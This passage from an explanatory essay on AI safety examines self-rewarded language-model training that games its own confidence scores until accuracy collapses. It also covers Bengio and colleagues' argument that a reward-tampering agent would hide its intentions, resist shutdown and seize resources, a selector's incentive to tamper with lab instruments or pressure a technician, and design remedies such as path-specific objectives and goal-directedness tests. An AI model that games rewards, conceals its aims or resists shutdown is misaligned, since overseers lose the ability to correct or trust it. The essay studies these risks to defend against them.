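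Another method rewards low entropy in the token predictions. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Shivam Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of entropy minimisation in this later stage of language-model training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that the method improved the scores of models of several families and sizes on mathematics and science tests. Models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions gained the most, but models that already followed them well also improved. Zhang and colleagues found little benefit for models that had already been through instruction training.

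### When confidence and accuracy part

For most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, accuracy rose for about 20 training steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level, but a model specialised in mathematics kept improving. The researchers also counted words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second look at an argument. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps, which fits the researchers' explanation that the model became too sure of its first attempt.

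Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, recorded a more complete failure. Between steps 30 and 80 of Intuitor training, the average self-certainty of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on held-out test problems fell from 73.43% to 0. In one answer they examined, the model repeatedly checked its list of the divisors of 284 but left out 142, which it had calculated a few lines earlier. Its self-certainty on that problem was higher than at the model's best stage.

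Rewarding agreement between answers can fail in the same way. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) has a model answer each problem several times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B, trained with this kind of reward, gave a final answer of 0 regardless of the problem. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It earned the full reward because all its attempts had ended with 0.

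*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five such rewards on one small model. All five raised accuracy at first and lowered it later, but the answers got worse in different ways. A reward for the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded more slowly. Majority voting still collapsed after about 1,000 steps in a run that combined the settings that had kept it most stable.

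Their mathematical analysis of majority voting explains why. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its most common answer. If each round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for changing the model. This multiplies the odds on the most common answer by the same factor every time. With a factor of 4, a 60% answer rises to 85.7%, then 96%, then 99%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right, so a correct answer that started at 40% would fall to 1% over the same three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, and the proof assumes that the most common answer stays the same.

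He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 single problems, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 of these runs, it became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. But making a model more confident can help it on problems where its confidence is a good guide to correctness. Training on any one of six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. He and colleagues also found that training on small datasets avoided collapse.

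Lu and colleagues had some success with a stricter reward. They rank the tokens in each answer from most to least certain and compare answers at ten points along the ranking. One answer beats another if it wins at eight or more of these points, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3% on 12 mathematics and science tests at the end of training, up from 39.2% before it. Collapse is therefore not inevitable over the training runs they tried, even though this reward also doesn't use correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when training without correct answers works, and notes that some reported gains may come from test problems leaking into the training data.

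These experiments show that optimisation can raise a number computed from a system's own probabilities while the system becomes less accurate. This can happen even if the system does not plan to deceive itself and cannot directly edit a stored credence. The evidence comes from small models, and a next-token probability is only loosely a belief about mathematics.

This evidence is also about certainty rather than information gain. The models carried out no experiments and received no new observations, and their reward did not depend on comparing a prior with a posterior. RLP, a method that He and colleagues describe, comes closer to information gain. It has a model reason before predicting the next token of an existing text, and rewards the reasoning according to how much it raises the probability of the actual token. Confidence alone earns no reward because the text determines which token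 is correct. Reasoning that raised the actual token's probability from 25% to 50% would earn 1 bit, while reasoning that made the model confident of a different token, and cut the actual token's probability from 25% to 5%, would lose 2.32 bits.

### Errors in an estimate of information gain

The 2025 design for the Scientist AI trains its experiment generator on a second network's estimates of expected information gain. A search for high estimates will tend to find overestimates as well as good experiments. Suppose the generator can choose the enzyme run with the added molecule, which the estimator correctly values at 0.531 bits, or any of 1,000 designs that would teach nothing. The estimator's errors on the worthless designs average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, there is a 98% chance that at least one worthless design scores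 higher than the useful run. The highest score among the worthless designs will average about 0.65 bits.

Sampling designs in proportion to their estimates, as a GFlowNet does, avoids searching for the largest error but doesn't solve the problem. If negative estimates count as zero, the false scores of the 1,000 worthless designs add up to about 80 bits, so the generator would propose the useful run less than 1% of the time. A sharper reward would concentrate the proposals on high estimates, including the false ones.

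Zhao and colleagues ran a test that bears on this, although their scorer measured confidence. They froze a copy of the original model and used it to score answers while the model in training kept changing. Around the 100th update, the model in training learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text raised the frozen scorer's self-certainty, answers became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. When the model in training scored its own answers instead, the exploit did not appear in that experiment. Lu and colleagues later showed that updating the scorer along with the model doesn't guarantee stable training.

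For experiments, the system could compare each estimate of information gain with the gain it records after the run. If a design with an estimate of 0.65 bits leaves the enzyme probabilities unchanged, the system can use the mistake to correct its estimator. This would miss errors in the predictor itself. If the predictor wrongly treats a random test as 90% reliable, the gain recorded after the first result will match the estimate. To catch that error, the designers would have to try the test on samples whose mechanism they already know. False estimates of this kind also affect the laboratory, because they waste real experiments, some of which could be dangerous.

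### From a false score to control of the surroundings

Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that a capable agent trained by reinforcement learning would be dangerous if it could falsify its score, because it would still have a use for the world. They compare the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly, it can take the fish from its trainer's hand.

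The argument has four steps:

1. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and that computer is part of the world on which the agent can act. Standard theory places the source of reward outside that world.
2. An agent that understands this can expect more reward from overwriting the stored number than from doing its tasks, because it can then have the maximum at every step. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for the result that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term expected reward does this.
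3. People who noticed would probably stop the tampering or switch the computer off, and either would end the stream of rewards.
4. The agent therefore has reason to hide its intentions until it can prevent interference, and then to secure electricity, spare parts and whatever else the computer needs. Bengio and colleagues think this could extend to control over much of society.

The same reasoning applies to a belief objective if the agent is pursuing the recorded number. The limit on how much the agent can actually learn does not limit that number. An agent can learn at most 1 bit from a coin, but if it has access to its score, it could record 1 bit at every step for as long as it runs.

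How much future reward a system has to protect after altering its beliefs depends on how the reward adds up over time. Suppose a system receives 1 point at every step at which it is certain about the coin. Once it sets its credence to 1, it can collect 1,000 points over 1,000 steps, and a 10% risk of shutdown at the start lowers its expected total by 100. If the designers instead reward it once for the fall in entropy, it receives 1 bit for the edit and loses no reward if it is shut down later. Bengio and colleagues assume the first kind of case, with rewards that continue to "the end of times".

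Another assumption is that the agent learns to pursue the stored number itself. If careful supervision prevents it from tampering during training, its experience fits two goals equally well: doing its tasks and raising the stored number. Bengio and colleagues hold that the second is the correct generalisation for an agent that maximises reward, because the stored number explains every reward it has received. They accept that a simpler agent may only associate reward with completed tasks, and that an agent would need a strong understanding of computing and machine learning to connect reward with the stored number. They also cite experiments in which leading models tampered with rewards in weak forms, in situations that researchers had set up for the purpose. Those experiments show that some tampering is possible, but not that training generally produces agents that would seek control to protect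 their tampering.

The clearest reply to the argument is an agent that judges its plans by its present beliefs and goals. If such an agent values accuracy about the coin, it gains nothing from a false record, just as Hibbard's delivery robot gains nothing from a false picture of delivered parcels. Everitt and Hutter point out that someone has to specify what the agent values, which is difficult for vague human aims, but accuracy on a fixed question is easier to specify. Such an agent would still have legitimate reasons to keep running and to protect its sensors, and the reply fails if training has produced an agent that pursues the record rather than accuracy.

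False beliefs could also make it harder for a system to defend itself. A system that chose its beliefs at random and became certain of them would soon misjudge its power supply and the people around it. It could protect a false score for long only if it kept its beliefs about threats accurate and falsified just the score, or beliefs that don't matter to its survival, such as one about a coin. An agent capable enough for the argument might manage this, but a model that answers 0 to every question could not. That model also had no way to guard its score, and the researchers could stop the training run.

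## Whether design can remove the incentive to act on the sources of evidence

Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that a system designing real experiments might try to "tamper with the sources of information gain". To prevent this, they propose that designers exclude tampering from the experiment's scope and treat the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it works out what an experiment would show. They say these measures would ensure that the AI does not plan to alter its code, or to alter its environment in unintended ways.

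The second part protects only the computer. In a hypothetical world that doesn't contain the AI's memory, a plan to rewrite that memory changes nothing and so gains the AI nothing. But that world still contains the instruments, the samples and the technicians. The system also cannot foresee that an experiment might damage its own computer. The proposal therefore has to rely mostly on excluding tampering from the experiment's scope, and it doesn't explain how to tell tampering from ordinary laboratory practice. LawZero's later requirement of consequence invariance doesn't solve this problem either, because Bengio and colleagues apply it to the predictor and leave any agency to the surrounding scaffold.

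### Which parts of an experiment a system has reason to change

A *causal influence diagram* helps to show where a system could gain by tampering. Its arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and special symbols mark the system's decision and the score it tries to raise. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its decision can change the score through that variable. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the score.

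Suppose a laboratory tells the two enzyme mechanisms apart by shining a laser on the sample. The technicians keep the laser at low power because a stronger beam could injure someone. At low power, a run points to the right mechanism 75% of the time, and at full power it would do so 95% of the time. If the selector can set the power as well as choose the run, its diagram has these arrows:

- choice → laser power
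- choice, laser power and enzyme mechanism → result
- choice, laser power and result → posterior
- posterior → information gain

The selector can have an incentive to act on the laser power, the result and the posterior, because chains of arrows lead from its choice through these to the information gain. It has no incentive to act on the enzyme's mechanism, because the mechanism was settled before the selector chose anything and no arrow leads into it.

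The expected information gain is 0.189 bits for a run at low power and 0.714 bits for a run at full power. If the selector chose full power but the laser stayed at low power, the gain would be only 0.189 bits. The selector therefore gains the other 0.525 bits through the laser.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish this incentive from the *value of control*, which is what a system would gain if it could set a variable. The enzyme's mechanism can have value of control even though the system can't change it. Suppose a different test comes out positive 90% of the time under the first mechanism and 50% of the time under the second. A negative result is more informative than a positive one, and it is more common under the second mechanism. If the system starts out considering the two mechanisms equally likely, it will gain 0.205 bits on average if the second is real and 0.089 bits if the first is.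 It would therefore benefit from making the second mechanism the real one, but it has no way to do so. Similarly, if the laser's power control were locked, the system couldn't change the power even if it would gain from doing so.

A diagram shows where an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and its accuracy depends on the designers knowing the causes. If the selector could also raise the power through a maintenance program missing from the diagram, the diagram would not show that incentive.

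Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It may gain by making its users emotional, since an emotional person's clicks may be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, so that changing the user no longer helps. But if engineers trained that model on people whom earlier posts had already changed, the reward would reflect those changes.

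### Holding the instrument in its normal state

Designers of an experiment selector could make the same change by calculating its score from a fixed description of the laser. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method. The designers first identify the *delicate* parts of the environment, meaning those for which it is hard to write a reward and easy to do harm by deliberate action. They then score each action as if the delicate parts had stayed in their normal state. If EIG(d, s) is the expected information gain from choice d with the laser in state s, the two scores are

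Ordinary score: EIG(d, the laser state that d brings about)

Path-specific score: EIG(d, the normal laser state)

| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| One run at low power | 0.189 bits | 0.189 bits |
| Two runs at low power | 0.332 bits | 0.332 bits |
| Raise the power, then one run | 0.714 bits | 0.189 bits |

The selector raises the power under the ordinary score, but does two runs at low power under the path-specific score, because raising the power doesn't increase that score. The path-specific score is therefore a concrete version of the designers' remedy, in which the selector can still consider plans that tamper with the laser but has no reason to prefer them.

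A system with this kind of score will still use an opportunity it didn't create. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short one 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long one. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path, because the person is no longer in the way. Similarly, if the technicians raised the laser power themselves, the selector would use the better readings.

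The designers have to decide what counts as normal. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

- **A trusted routine.** The designers predict how the delicate part would develop if a policy they trust were choosing the actions. For the laser, this might be the usual maintenance schedule.
- **A rule for natural change.** The designers estimate how the delicate part tends to change over time, such as how fast the laser loses power.
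- **The present state.** The designers assume that the delicate part stays as it is, which works if they expect little change.

In all three cases, the estimate must not depend on the system's own choice, or the incentive returns.

When effects unfold over more than one step, this score cannot be measured by experiment, because the same intermediate event can carry both the effects that should count and those that should not. A simulation can separate them, which suits the experiment generator in the 2025 design because its reward already comes from simulated results. The protection is then limited by how accurately the simulation models the laboratory.

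Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent accidents. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating users' interests as delicate. Those interests drifted less than with ordinary training, with no noticeable loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They say stability seems hard to prove. A selector with no reason to raise the laser's power could still wear the laser out with hundreds of runs, so the laboratory would need separate rules against damage.

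### Calibration and tampering

A score that ignores improvements to the instrument also ignores repairs that the technicians would welcome. It still rewards checking the instrument, because that doesn't require changing it. Suppose someone may have swapped two cables, so that a detector is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. However often the selector runs the enzyme sample, it learns nothing about the mechanism. But if it first runs a sample whose mechanism the laboratory already knows, one run of the enzyme sample provides an expected 0.320 bits of information about the mechanism. The selector therefore has an incentive to run the known sample even if the designers hold the detector's state fixed, because it gains by learning what that state is.

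In a causal diagram, swapping the cables back has the same structure as raising the laser power, because both adjustments change the instrument and make its readings more informative. The technicians want one and not the other because of the danger to people, which expected information gain does not measure, so the designers have to specify which adjustments are acceptable. One solution is to include routine maintenance in the normal state and leave the work to people. The selector can then assume well-kept instruments when it plans and has no reason to adjust them, but it will overvalue its experiments if nobody does the maintenance.

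Everitt and Hutter hoped to avoid drawing up such a list. Their rule against rigged sensors refers only to the agent's beliefs, so designers don't have to say which actions count as tampering. The rule would catch a selector that fed itself false readings and believed them, but not one that raised the laser power, because the stronger laser gives real evidence and the average belief the selector expects to have afterwards is the same as its present one. The rule therefore covers fake evidence but not real evidence obtained by unacceptable means. Everitt and Hutter considered only a single action and a single reward, and they left open how to give an agent beliefs that reliably satisfy their conditions.

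### When the source is a person

Suppose the selector needs to know whether a sample was left out overnight, and only one technician can tell it. Her answer is more informative if she remembers clearly and feels free to admit a mistake. The selector could promise that nobody will be blamed, threaten her, or read her private messages to check her story. Expected information gain ranks these options only by how much they would reveal.

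Farquhar and colleagues give people's beliefs and preferences as examples of delicate states, partly because it may be unethical to write down which ones a machine should bring about. If the designers score each question as if the technician's willingness to talk stayed at its normal level, the selector gains nothing by threatening her or by earning her trust.

Holding everything about the technician fixed would go too far. A question can produce an answer only by changing what she is thinking about, so if the designers ignored every effect on her mind, no question would be worth asking. They would have to treat her momentary response to the question as an ordinary effect and her memory, fears and loyalties as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues list both the choice of variables and the difficulty of observing beliefs among the obstacles to their method. With the technician, both obstacles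 arise at once, since a question can frighten her or suggest an answer while she is replying.

If the selector is studying her opinion of the drug, its questions can change that opinion, so the diagram has an arrow from the choice to the hidden fact. Asking what she thought that morning removes the arrow, but the way the selector asks may still change how she remembers her opinion.

### Narrowing what the selector does

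Designers can also restrict the selector's task without changing the score. Each restriction below removes some arrows from the diagram and leaves others.

If the score counts only the gain from the next experiment, the selector has no reason to gather equipment, keep an informant available or avoid being shut down afterwards. It can still gain by raising the laser power if one "experiment" can include both the change and the run, so the designers have to limit what a single proposal can contain. They would also have to avoid choosing among versions of the selector by how much each had learned over several months, since that would favour versions that prepare for later experiments. The restriction can also make the selector miss experiments that are informative only in combination. If the cables may have been swapped, for example, neither a test on a known sample nor a run on the enzyme sample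 reveals anything about the enzyme by itself, so a selector that looks only one step ahead values both at 0 bits and runs neither.

Asking a fixed question about something already settled removes the arrow into the hidden fact, so there is no reason to change the answer or create new puzzles. It also limits the total gain. But it can still leave an incentive to act on the sources of evidence. In the laser example, the question about the enzyme was fixed throughout, and the selector still stood to gain 0.525 bits through the laser.

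The technicians could write a fixed list of approved experiments that specifies every setting, including the laser power. The selector could then affect the laboratory only through runs that someone had examined. But if the list included a full-power run meant for rare use, the selector would choose it whenever it was the most informative. A fixed list would also defeat much of the purpose of the 2025 generator, which is to search among more experiments than anyone could list. As a compromise, the technicians could let the generator combine approved steps within approved limits, but then they could no longer inspect every combination in advance.

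Having people run the experiments gives them a chance to refuse a dangerous one. It does not remove the incentive to act on the laser, since the theorem by Everitt and colleagues applies to any chain of arrows, including one that passes through a technician who follows instructions. If the selector earns its score only when someone carries out its proposal, human execution can also create a new incentive to make the proposal persuasive or play down its risk.

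The 2025 design avoids this last problem. It calculates each experiment's value assuming that someone performs it, so a persuasive description scores no higher than a plain one. The incentive to persuade would appear if the designers later retrained the generator on information from experiments that people had agreed to run.

Having people run the experiments works well with simulated scoring. People can refuse to run a harmful experiment, and the selector gains nothing by persuading them to run it. But they still have to recognise the harm, which is harder when the experiment is novel.

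### Testing whether a selector adapts

Designers also need a way to check whether a design has removed the incentive. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test based on their definition of agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on an icy floor that usually finds cheese on its right. If the ice changed so that the mouse tended to slide in the opposite direction to the one it chose, and the mouse learned this, it would set off to the left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not move if the pipe became wider.

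Engineers could apply the test to a selector by rewiring the power control so that turning it up dims the laser, and then letting the selector learn about the change. A selector that recalculates expected information gain would start turning the control down, so it counts as an agent under this definition. A generator whose training had ended would not adapt until someone retrained it. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in ordinary reinforcement learning the finished policy is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy if the world had been different.

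A second step separates what a system values for its own sake from what it uses as a means. The mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese, so it would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. Engineers could likewise keep all results from reaching the selector's beliefs, tell it so, and rewire the laser again. If the selector no longer adapts, the laser mattered to it only as a source of evidence. They could then restore the results but fix the recorded score at a constant. A selector that stops adapting at this point was pursuing the record, while one that continues was pursuing something earlier in the chain, such as its beliefs.

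A predictor also changes its answers when engineers rewire the laser, because the correct answers have changed. But it would change them even if nobody used them. Kenton and colleagues count an output as a decision only if it stops adapting once its effects are cut off, so the predictor's answers are not decisions by their definition.

The 2025 experiment generator is harder to classify. Its training assumes that someone performs each experiment, so it would keep adapting even if the laboratory ignored all its proposals. Its proposals would therefore count as decisions in a diagram that includes the simulated results, but not in one containing only real events. The classification makes little difference to the technicians, because if the simulation rewards a higher laser power, the generator will propose it, and anyone who carries out the proposal will raise the power of the real laser.

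### Measuring how strongly it pursues a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this yes-or-no test with a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among n options, the measure in bits is

max over β of the average of log₂ [ n × P_β(choice) ]

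where P_β gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), and β describes how reliably the system pursues the goal. A mouse that can go left or right and always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.278 bits, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The measure gives some support to the designers' preference for sampling. In the earlier example with two doses, a GFlowNet proposed the more informative dose three times out of four, so it scores 0.189 bits for pursuing information. A maximiser that always proposed that dose would score 1 bit. But the same choices would fit a goal of using up the chemical equally well, so engineers would have to vary which dose was informative and check whether the selector's choices changed to match.

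Easy tasks provide little evidence. If nine of the ten runs on a menu are equally informative, a selector that always picks one of the nine scores only 0.152 bits. If only one run is informative and the selector always finds it, it scores 3.32 bits. MacDermott and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small simulated grid, where the measured pursuit of the reward fell as they enlarged the goal area.

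A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues applies when the question and the prior are fixed and the selector's choice can affect its posterior only through events in the laboratory, namely which run takes place, at what power and with what result. The selector must then score at least as high on their measure of goal-directedness for pursuing some outcome among those events as for pursuing a particular kind of posterior. The result is fairly weak, because the run that takes place is almost the same as the choice, and they warn that any deterministic system can appear fully goal-directed towards its own actions.

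Engineers could instead measure goal-directedness towards the laser power alone. Under this measure, consistently avoiding an outcome counts as just as goal-directed as seeking it, so a selector that always left the power low would score as high as one that always raised it. Rewiring the control, as in the test by Kenton and colleagues, would help show whether the selector's use of the laser depends on what the laser can reveal.

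The measure also requires engineers to run different policies in the environment, which may be impractical or unsafe outside a simulation. It detects only the goals engineers think to look for, so a selector that had learned to pressure the technicians could score 0 in a test that recorded only the laser.
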